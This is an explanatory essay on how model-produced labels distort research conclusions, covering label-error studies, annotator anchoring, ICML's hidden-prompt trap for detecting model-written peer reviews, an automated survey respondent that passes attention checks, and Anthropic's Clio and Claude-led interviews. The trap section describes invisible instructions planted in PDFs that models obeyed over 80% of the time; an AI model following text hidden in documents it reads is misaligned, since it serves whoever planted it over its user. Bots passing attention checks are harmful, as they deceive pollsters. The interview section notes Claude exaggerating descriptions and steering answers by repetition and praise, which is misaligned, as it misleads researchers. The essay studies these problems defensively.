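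A more accurate labeller can bias an estimate more than a less accurate one. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates a drug trial in which the drug's true effect on adverse events is 1.0 on the scale of the analysis. With random labelling errors, the estimate was 0.62. Two other labellers had higher overall accuracy, but made their errors mostly in one group. The one that missed adverse events among treated patients gave 0.37, which made the drug look safer than it was, and the one that missed them in the control group gave 1.43.

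In all these examples the label is the outcome, but researchers also use labels to form the groups they compare. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) does this in an analysis of pay in LinkedIn job postings. A model labelled which jobs were remote, and it tended to miss the better-paid remote ones. Although the labels passed a precision check, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small.

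In an invented example, 100 remote jobs pay $120,000, another 100 pay $80,000, and 800 office jobs pay $70,000, so remote jobs pay $30,000 more on average. Suppose a model misses half of the best-paid remote jobs but makes no other errors. Its precision is perfect, because every job it labels remote is remote. But the average for the remote group falls to about $93,300, the missed jobs raise the other group's average to about $72,900, and the gap shrinks to about $20,400. Researchers can find the errors only by reading postings labelled as not remote, just as a screening team has to read some of its rejects.

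### The LLM hacking study

The largest test of how often label errors change a conclusion is a study of "LLM hacking", which its researchers define as any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, on subjects from party manifestos to hate speech. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers formed 2,361 hypotheses by splitting the texts into two groups, either by keyword or by recorded facts such as the author's sex, and asking whether a label was more common in one group.

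They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with a model's labels for the same texts, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a significant difference that the human labels showed, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

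The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they showed none. GPT-4o's labels produced a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time, a total error rate of 36%. The average of the two error rates is 31%, the study's figure for the best models. For the smallest models, with about a billion parameters, the risk was about 50%, barely better than the 53% from assigning labels at random.

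Missed differences were the most common mistake in every model family, which is expected if errors shrink differences. But shrinkage cannot explain the false positives. Random labels produced a false difference in only 8% of cases, so the models' rate of 26% suggests that their error rates often differed between the groups. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by about 40% on average.

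The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, from 5% or less for detecting humour with some models to over 65% for some judgements of ideology and factual accuracy. The strongest predictor of a wrong conclusion was whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, followed by the task and then by how close the result was to the significance threshold. The false positive rate reached nearly 70% when the human labels had only just failed to show a significant difference. Labelling accuracy mattered less. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Adding detail or examples to the prompt made almost no difference after accounting for the other factors. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation, so a researcher could not have used them to tell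 reliably which results to distrust.

Larger models reduced the risk, with diminishing returns. In the Llama family, the risk fell from 50% at one billion parameters to 37% at eight billion and 32% at 70 billion. The researchers also tested methods of correcting the labels and found that human annotations gave important protection against false positives.

### Choosing the result by choosing the prompt

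A dishonest researcher could get a desired answer by choosing the model and prompt. In the same data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even using only the seven best models, a researcher could have invented a difference 70% of the time and hidden one 68% of the time.

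These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each give 35 combinations, and 35 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 83% of the time even with perfect labels. The study's combinations were not independent, because they labelled the same texts, but the 70% is still better evidence of the danger of choosing among many results than of the quality of any one model. At least one combination also gave the correct conclusion for nearly every hypothesis, so a reader who sees a single result cannot know how many prompts the researcher tried.

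Researchers can reduce this freedom by registering the model, prompt and analysis in advance and reporting every combination they tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis using a model that has not yet been released, so that nobody can try it beforehand.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the choice of model and prompt as a source of uncertainty. In his applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored this choice were 53–70% too small. If the same were true of the two parties' posts, the false gap of four standard errors would be only about 1.3 to 2, and the researchers would be much less sure of it. Averaging over several models and prompts is a good precaution, but it won't help if every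 model misreads sarcasm.

### Whether the human labels were right

The LLM hacking study treats human labels as the truth. Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should not do this automatically. They found that models disagreed with each other far more on texts that people also disagreed about, and concluded that many apparent model errors reflect ambiguous texts or unclear rules. When a model and a person disagree, either could be wrong, or both readings could be defensible.

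This criticism applies only partly to the LLM hacking study, because it excluded texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Ambiguity therefore cannot explain most of the errors on tasks with several annotators. But at least a dozen of the 37 tasks had only one human label per text, so disagreement could not be detected, and some of the "wrong" conclusions on those tasks may have come from human mistakes. Human annotators can also make more errors on texts from one group, for instance if they misread a dialect that the group uses more.

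The definition of a wrong conclusion can also count small differences as errors. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the researchers count the conclusion as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. They checked for this and found that the two estimates were statistically distinguishable in 58–66% of the cases they had counted as wrong. In the rest, the model's labels may have done little more than push a borderline result across the threshold. The 31% is therefore best read as the risk of reaching a different verdict from the one human labels would have given, which is somewhat less alarming than a 31% risk of being badly wrong. The average risk stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the human-based verdicts.

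The models in the study are also old. The strongest commercial one was GPT-4o, from 2024, while Nakamura and colleagues tested models as recent as GPT-5.5. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but Nakamura and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts, not whether comparisons between groups were correct. A model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still be consistently biased against one group's style. Combining labels from three people partly cancels out their individual biases, but labels from a single model all share that model's bias.

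### When the two groups are the outputs of two models

The LLM hacking study compared groups of mostly human texts, such as the manifestos of two parties. The labeller's error rate is more likely to differ between groups when the groups are the outputs of two AI models. People in the same party write in many ways, but a model tends to have one recognisable style, so any feature of that style that causes labelling errors recurs throughout its answers.

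Suppose researchers want to know whether model X or model Y gives evasive answers more often. Y often opens with warnings before answering in full, and the labelling model mistakes 12% of Y's full answers for evasions, compared with 5% of X's. If both models are evasive 20% of the time and the labeller's recall is 85% for both, it will label about 21% of X's answers and 26.6% of Y's as evasive. These are the same figures as in the example of the two parties, and they make Y appear significantly more evasive than X.

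Recall can also differ if the labeller shares one model's mistakes. Suppose the task is to find factual errors, 20% of each model's answers contain one, and the labeller comes from X's family. Because it makes some of the same mistakes as X, it catches 70% of X's errors and 90% of Y's. With a false-positive rate of 5% for both, X's measured error rate is 18% and Y's is 22%. X looks more accurate because of the mistakes it shares with the labeller, so the evaluation is circular even without any self-preference.

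To detect either problem, researchers need human labels for a sample of each model's outputs, and they have to calculate recall and false-positive rates separately for each model. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B labelled how several models responded when users disagreed with them, and an expert labelled 320 responses from across the models. On one central label, kappa (a chance-corrected measure of agreement, like alpha) was 0.52 between the expert and Llama, about the same as the 0.54 between two experts. But that figure pools all the models, so it could hide a large difference between them. Even if there had been only two models, 160 responses from each would be too few to reliably detect a difference in false-positive rates like the one between X and Y.

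The people who label the sample should not know which model wrote each response. The annotators for *PragReST* worked this way. Hiding the names prevents people from favouring a model they like, although they may still recognise its style. It does not reduce the labelling model's errors, which come from the text itself.

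## When the human judge has seen or used the model's answer

Human judges often reach their answers with the model's help, even though researchers who check the model's labels against human ones assume the judges worked without it. Many projects openly show annotators a model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. In others, annotators, survey respondents or reviewers privately consult a model and submit its answer as their own.

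Either way, the model looks more accurate than it is. Suppose it agrees with independent human labels on a share *q* of items. If people go along with it on a share *a* of the items where they would otherwise have disagreed, the measured agreement is

*q* + *a*(1 − *q*).

A model that agrees with annotators 70% of the time when they work independently will appear to agree 85% of the time if they see its answers first and accept half of the ones they would have disputed. The annotators will also catch only half of the model's errors that they would have caught alone.

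When annotators review a model's suggested labels, the errors they accept raise only that model's score. Suppose models X and Y each match independent yes-or-no labels on 70 of 100 items. Both are right on 50, each is right alone on another 20, and both are wrong on 10. If annotators review X's labels and accept half of its errors, both where Y is right and where Y is also wrong, X scores 85 and Y scores 65 against the reviewed labels, although they are equally accurate on the independent ones.

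### Correcting suggested labels

Psychologists call the influence of a suggested answer "anchoring". Schroeder and colleagues measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. Most of them labelled 200 quotes from New York community conversations about health and COVID-19 vaccines, using a codebook of 20 labels. Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

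| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The last two results with suggestions come from the workers who saw the plain list.

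The suggestions saved no time, although workers who saw them spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. These workers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as workers who did not see suggestions. The rise in agreement from 40% to between 81% and 87% means, by the formula above, that the majority adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the labels it would otherwise have left out.

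GPT-4's F1 score rose by 0.32 even though its labels had not changed. Llama 3.1 70B gained about as much when workers reviewed its suggestions. A researcher using the unassisted labels would have concluded that New Yorkers rarely based vaccine decisions on data, but this motive was nearly five times as common in the assisted labels. Agreement between annotators also rose, but because everyone had seen the same suggestions, the increase was not the sign of reliable labels that researchers usually take it to be.

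The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The codebook was hard to apply and the workers often disagreed, so some suggestions may have reminded them of labels they had overlooked. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with unassisted people, which could mean that both models applied the codebook better than those people did or that both made the same mistakes. Both models are old, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts, or people who know the community, might resist suggestions more than crowd workers did.

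Anchoring also affects tasks with a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure for any error they flagged. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of accuracy was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured at least a week earlier, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts.

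Most labelling software makes accepting a suggestion easier than changing it, so it probably encourages the same behaviour. Designers could require annotators to type the answer either way, but that would lose much of the time that suggestions are meant to save.

### When suggestions make people more accurate

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions about cases correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check court rulings against parties that never responded. The assistant outperformed unassisted people on every legal requirement. People who used it followed some of its errors but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its incorrect advice.

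Whether a model's suggestions help depends on who is right when the person and the model disagree, and on how well the person can tell. Suppose a doctor gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 85. The model is right on 22 of the doctor's 30 errors and wrong on 7 of the cases she got right. If she adopts 14 of the 22 right answers and 3 of the 7 wrong ones, she finishes with 81. A weaker model that gets only 50 cases right might be right on 10 of her errors and wrong on 30 of the cases she got right. If she adopts its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, she gains about 6 cases, loses about 13, and finishes with about 63.

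People are often poor at telling good advice from bad. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions the model got right and did not change significantly on the questions it got wrong. Accuracy on the questions it got wrong had little room to fall, since even participants who rejected the model's suggestion answered only 29% of them correctly.

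Citations can make a model's wrong answers harder to detect. Physicians who judged that a cited source supported the model's answer adopted correct advice more often (77%, compared with 34% without such support) but resisted wrong advice far less often (35%, compared with 92%). Because the physicians rated the sources themselves, these figures may partly reflect how convinced they already were. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, found that the safest kind of help was to show people evidence without the model's verdict. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly and did not significantly reduce it on the rest. But the model still selects the evidence, and the reader won't know if it leaves out the decisive source.

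Labels that a model has helped to improve are still unsuitable for grading that model. If the cases in the doctor example call for yes-or-no answers, the stronger model agrees with the doctor's unaided answers on 71 cases and with her assisted answers on 88. The model is actually right on 85, so the assisted answers happen to give the closer estimate of its accuracy. But a majority vote of several independent doctors would move the 71 towards 85, as long as they make different mistakes. A vote of doctors who had all seen the model's answers would still favour that model, giving it an advantage over a rival.

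Subjective tasks may have no correct answer that a model's suggestions could help people reach. If researchers want to know how people interpret a text, a suggestion that changes those interpretations changes what the researchers are trying to measure.

### Annotators and respondents who use models secretly

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. They combined a text classifier with records of what the workers typed and pasted. The study was small, and summarising is unusually tempting to hand to a model, so the estimate doesn't apply directly to labelling, or to crowd workers today. But hidden use is harder to detect in labelling, because a worker who only clicks on categories leaves no text to classify.

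When annotators use a model's answers without disclosing it, the model can seem to agree with them more than they agree with each other. Suppose any two annotators working alone agree on 70% of items, and the model also agrees with each of them on 70%. If each annotator copies the model on a random 40% of items, the model's measured agreement with them rises to 82%. Agreement between two annotators rises only to about 75%, because both copy the model on only 16% of items. Researchers often compare these two numbers to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, and in this case they would wrongly conclude that the model does better than a person.

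Software can also replace the person completely. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an automated respondent that keeps a consistent persona and answers whole questionnaires. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions that survey companies use to catch careless people and bots. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses could have reversed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election. The numbers are small partly because those polls were close. The study did not measure how common this kind of survey fraud is.

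People conceal AI use in other work too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48,340 employees. About half said they had used AI against their organisation's rules, and over half said they had hidden their use and presented AI output as their own.

### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The best evidence on hidden use of language models by expert judges comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. In the main track, each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. The organisers never imposed the ban on anyone who had asked for the permissive policy.

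The organisers enforced the ban with a trap based on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added invisible text to the PDF instructing any language model that read the file to include both in its review. Software then searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, since a reviewer might have noticed the trap and mentioned it.

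*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use models. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the trap had flagged more than half of their reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own submissions considered. The conference rejected the 497 papers tied to those 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

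ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one of its roughly 53,000 conservative-policy reviews at 1 in 10,000. An ordinary detector of AI text relies on style, so it can repeatedly flag a person who happens to write like a model. ICML's organisers choose the phrases at random, so a reviewer's style has no influence on the choice. The pool of phrases still has to be large. One scheme that Rao and colleagues tested had only 1,200 possible opening phrases, and a 1 in 1,200 chance of a match could produce about 44 false alarms in 53,000 reviews.

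However, the method misses most model use. It works only if the reviewer uploads the PDF, the model follows the instruction, and the phrases remain in the submitted review. Most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time in ICML's tests, but reviewers could remove it or reword the output, and the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless cases. A match also doesn't show how much of the judgement was the reviewer's own.

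The trap flagged 1.5% of reviews under the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The 1,486 respondents, who included some senior committee members, were a small and self-selected part of the conference. People who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer, even anonymously.

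Pangram, a commercial detector, classified only about half of a sample of reviews written under the ban as fully human. That result probably overstates rule-breaking, because detectors can mistake polishing for AI writing. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labeled reviews as AI-written when people had written them and a model had only polished them. Semafor's figure of 21% likely AI-generated reviews at another AI conference in 2025 may also be too high for this reason.

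### Whether the ban changed the reviews

ICML also ran a randomised experiment in which the organisers took papers whose authors accepted either policy and moved a random tenth to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the reviewing rated them very slightly higher. The organisers also randomly assigned reviewers who had no preference to one of the two policies, and scores for the 940 papers reviewed under both again barely differed.

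Models may still affect reviewers' judgements despite these results, because the organisers randomised the policy rather than model use, and many reviewers ignored the policy. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy, so the policy changed only about 13 reviews in 100. The confidence interval for the policy's effect on scores runs from about −0.07 to +0.07 on a six-point scale. If the whole effect came from those 13% of reviews, using a model could have raised or lowered their scores by up to about half a point. If the policy changed model use by 69 percentage points, as the survey suggests, the limit is about 0.1 points.

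*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICML and two similar conferences. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, and reviews written entirely by a model barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Reviewers chose for themselves whether to use a model, so the leniency may have come partly from the kind of reviewer who does. The ICML experiment avoids that problem but is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

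### Objections to the traps

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attacked the ICML action in the argmin post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. He thinks conference reviewing is already so overloaded and arbitrary that policing it is absurd, and that adding rules makes it more mechanical and so easier to hand to a model. He also expects reviewers to check for hidden text next year. He gets some numbers wrong, including the number of submissions, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

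Recht is probably right about next year, and Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap is easy to avoid. His broader argument is weaker, because there is still a reason to stop people from submitting a machine's opinion as their own, even when the system is overloaded. Rejecting papers is harder to defend, because it punishes the reviewer's co-authors and a bad review is not evidence about the quality of the reviewer's own paper. The organisers did at least target people who had explicitly agreed to a rule, and a conference has few other penalties that a volunteer reviewer would fear.

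NeurIPS hid similar instructions in the papers it sent out for review in 2026. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover found one after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and recommended rejection, then reversed his recommendation when he found another in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they tell anyone who reports a hidden instruction not to penalise the paper, but reviewers who don't report one don't get that message.

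Auer also objects that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey argues that it blames them too much for wider problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and shared the method with NeurIPS, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support".

NeurIPS's version may also carry a greater risk of false accusations. The Transmitter's examples of the NeurIPS phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Atito saw the same instruction in all four of her papers, and if every paper had the same ordinary phrases, NeurIPS would lack the protection that random selection gave ICML. The organisers have not explained how they test for matches, saying that discussing the details would make the trap less effective.

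The rule may have confused people. The Transmitter says reviewers could use chatbots for background research, but the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook forbids any model except an approved one on specified papers.

### Keeping an independent judgement

Annotators can record their own answer before they see the model's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers, used this method. An expert then re-examined cases where people and the model had disagreed, and found some oversights by the annotators. This method keeps an independent label for evaluating the model, and the model's answers can still be used to correct people's oversights. But people have to label every item, so it saves no labour. The expert's revised labels are no longer independent, and reviewing disagreements doesn't catch errors that people and the model share. Annotators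 who see the model's answer after each of their own may also gradually start to label as it does.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* similarly requires reviewers who use a model to also submit their original, self-written assessment. ICLR treats a machine-written original as misrepresentation, though it has no reliable way to detect one.

Researchers can also withhold the model's suggestions from a random part of the data. Suppose annotators label 4,000 posts and see no suggestion for 400 of them. If they agree with the model on 70% of those 400 and on 85% of the rest, the suggestions caused a shift of about 15 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. A five-point shift or an effect on a rare label would be hard to detect reliably. The 400 posts also provide independent labels for estimating the model's accuracy and statistically correcting the other labels.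 This adds little work, because the annotators were going to read those posts anyway.

In a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS is randomly withholding model assistance from some reviews, whereas AAAI gave every paper an AI review. Volunteer reviewers get no model for some papers, open-ended use of one for others, and structured guidance in using one for the rest (NeurIPS, 2026). Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of assistance, if any, the reviewer had. The comparison will understate the effect of assistance if reviewers secretly use a model on the papers meant to have none.

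Only supervision deals directly with secret use. Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted workers took 54 seconds per item. At that pace, one person needs about 60 hours to label all 4,000 posts but only six to label a random 400. A team could therefore have two people label those 400 in a room without phones or internet access, paying for about 12 hours of work, the room and a supervisor. Such supervision isn't practical for a conference with more than 17,000 reviewers around the world, and it limits a labelling project to people who can attend. In surveys, in-person interviews keep out automated respondents, but they cost far more and may make people less candid about sensitive subjects.

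Supervised labels can also help estimate how often unsupervised annotators secretly use the model. If remote annotators agree with the model on 82% of posts and supervised ones on 70%, the formula at the start of this section implies that the remote group copied the model on about 40% of the posts where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. This estimate assumes that both groups would agree with the model equally often without copying, but the remote annotators might interpret the codebook more as the model does.

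## Finding patterns in interviews and other open text

A researcher who labels posts as attacks or not attacks knows the categories before reading any posts, but one who interviews people about their hopes and fears often has to work out the categories as well as count how often each one appears. Researchers now use language models for both tasks, following one of two procedures.

In the first, people read some of the interviews and write a codebook, and a model applies it to the full set. People can then label a sample and measure the model's recall and false-positive rate for each category, as they would for any labelling task. An "other" category can catch themes missing from the codebook, if someone reads what the model puts there.

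In the second procedure, the themes come from the texts. A model first writes a short answer to one question about each interview, such as "What is this person worried about?" A program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. A method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups, where *k* is a number the researcher chooses. It places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each round reduces the total

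Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the embedding of interview *i* and *c*ᵢ is the centre of its group. Finally, a model reads examples from each group and gives the group a name and a description.

The groups that k-means finds can depend on where its centres start and on how the model words its summaries. Suppose that 60 of 200 people fear for their livelihoods and 45 fear surveillance. If the model summarises 35 of the 60 as fearing "losing their job" and the other 25 as fearing "lower pay", k-means may split the 60 into two groups, which would make surveillance the largest theme.

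### Clio and its later warnings

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the second kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built it to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and k-means groups the summaries. A model then names the groups. The system discards any group with too few users or conversations, then arranges thousands of narrow groups under a few dozen broad ones. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

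To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This 2024 result is now mostly of historical interest, and even then it covered only the easier part of the task. Conversations written to fit a category are tidier than real ones, and the test didn't measure whether Clio would come up with useful categories.

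Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026, it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use the tool on about 250,000 conversations. The guidance Anthropic wrote for them, included in its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), is much more cautious than you would expect from the 94% figure.

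According to this guidance, the tool can invent findings. If researchers ask for every user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one even for a person who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps inferring that they prefer sitting still. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the results will overstate how often problems occur. Claude also tends to exaggerate, so a group's description may call ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic's own prompt contributes to this because it includes a slight preference for groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour.

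The tool also loses detail. It assigns each conversation to a single group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, and it merges groups that are too small to release. In the original validation, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Anthropic warns that it measured accuracy only for questions about topics, so those figures are not evidence of how well the tool judges a user's emotions or a model's behaviour.

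Two runs of open-ended grouping on the same data produce different groups, and a difference in size between two groups may be random. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, together with open-ended groups to describe what each category contains.

Small changes in a question's wording can matter too. Anthropic had the outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody is allowed to read the underlying conversations. Interview researchers can avoid this problem if participants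 consent to having people read the transcripts.

Researchers can also measure how stable their themes are by repeating the analysis. Suppose one run puts interviews 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in another, and a second run pairs 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6. The second run keeps together two of the six pairs that the first run grouped together (1 with 2, and 5 with 6), or 33%. A theme whose members stay together in most runs is stable, though not necessarily right. At Clio's 2024 price, ten runs on 100,000 conversations would cost about $490.

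### Claude interviews its users

Anthropic has also had Claude conduct interviews, in a first test with 1,250 professionals (Anthropic, 2025). Staff gave the interviewing tool their research goals and their hypotheses about each group of participants, Claude drafted questions, and people edited them. Claude then held conversations of 10 to 15 minutes and helped analyse them. Anthropic published the transcripts with the participants' consent, so anyone can recode them and compare the results.

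In that test, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. When Anthropic classified actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47% and 49%. Both sets of figures could be right, because the samples contained different people and users may rework an answer after the conversation ends. But even perfectly labelled interviews show only how people describe their behaviour, which may differ from what they do.

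Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) reports a much larger study. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked a fixed set of questions and added its own follow-ups. Classifiers powered by Claude then sorted the answers, and Claude chose representative quotations.

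The table shows all nine categories of hopes and the nine most common concerns.

| Main hope (one per person) | Share | Concern (as many as apply) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Human autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
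| Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

Another 11.7% thought AI was too restricted, 11.2% worried about wellbeing and dependency, 10.8% about sycophancy (AI that agrees too readily), and 6.7% about existential risk. About 11% had no concerns.

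Each person in the table is counted under one main hope but any number of concerns, with an average of 2.3. The shares for hopes therefore add up to about 100%, and a person who wanted both to learn and to start a business counts only once. Because hopes and concerns are counted differently, the table doesn't show that more people worry about unreliability (26.7%) than hope for professional excellence (18.8%).

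Other figures from the same interviews suggest how much the rule matters. Classifiers that searched the whole interview for benefits found that 50% of people mentioned saving time, although only 11.1% had "time freedom" as their main hope. Learning rose from 8.4% to 33%. Among concerns, unreliability rose from 26.7% to 37% when the classifiers searched the whole interview instead of only the answer to the question about concerns. The categories are not identical (saving time at work is not the same as wanting more time with family), but a newspaper could truthfully report either 11% or 50% under nearly the same headline.

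### How accurate the labels are

The main report does not give a rate of agreement between the classifiers and human readers. It describes a manual review of the quotations to remove details that could identify people. Anthropic says in its general description of the interviewing tool that researchers help validate and interpret the findings, but this does not show how often the classifiers and human readers agreed.

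This matters more because the study is large. If the participants were a random sample, the margin of error on the 22.3% who worried about jobs would be only about 0.3 points. A classifier that wrongly labeled 5% of the other participants as worried about jobs would add about four points to that figure.

At least one published quotation seems to be wrongly placed under misinformation. The report defines that category by deepfakes, propaganda and the loss of a shared reality, but the person quoted says an assistant sounds sure and is often wrong, which is a complaint about unreliability. The classifiers could give an answer several labels, so this person may count under both categories. If the classifiers also labeled many similar complaints as misinformation, the 13.6% for that category is too high.

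Claude also rated each person's overall attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more. A chart of regions gives the average share with "negative" attitudes as 33%, so it apparently counts neutral scores of 4 as negative. Classifiers also have trouble with neutral attitudes. For a different study, Anthropic tested a sentiment classifier on public datasets. It was right 84.1% of the time when it had to choose between positive and negative, and 67.6% when neutral was a third option.

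The report calls concern about jobs the strongest predictor of a person's attitude to AI. But Claude inferred both the concern and the attitude from the same transcript, so a gloomy tone could lead it to lower the attitude score and also to read an ambiguous remark as concern about jobs. This could make the link look stronger than it is. A separate multiple-choice question about attitudes would have avoided the problem.

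### Who took part, and what Claude said to them

The participants were active Claude users who were willing to talk to Claude about AI. Of these, 81% said AI had taken a step towards their vision, but the sample mostly excluded people who had tried AI and given up on it. Nearly half of the participants lived in North America or Western Europe, so unless Anthropic weighted the results, the global percentages mostly reflect where Claude has users.

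A participant's blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, includes a full transcript of his interview with Claude. Claude first asks what he last used a chatbot for, then what he would choose if AI could help with anything in his life, and then about a time when AI felt like a step towards that vision. After these questions, it asks whether AI might develop in ways contrary to his vision or values. By that point he has described a hope and recalled a success, which probably makes his answers more positive and ties his concerns to his hopes.

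The participant says once that he wants to be the conductor of the symphony. Claude calls this a powerful image and uses the word "conductor" six times in the rest of the interview. It also describes a sense of control as central to his vision, then asks what it would mean if AI systems did what they wanted instead of following instructions. This repetition makes one theme more prominent in the transcript that a classifier later reads, although good interviewers also repeat people's words, and the participant had raised control himself. Praise may also encourage people to continue in the same direction. One transcript is not enough to tell how often Claude did this in the other 80,507.

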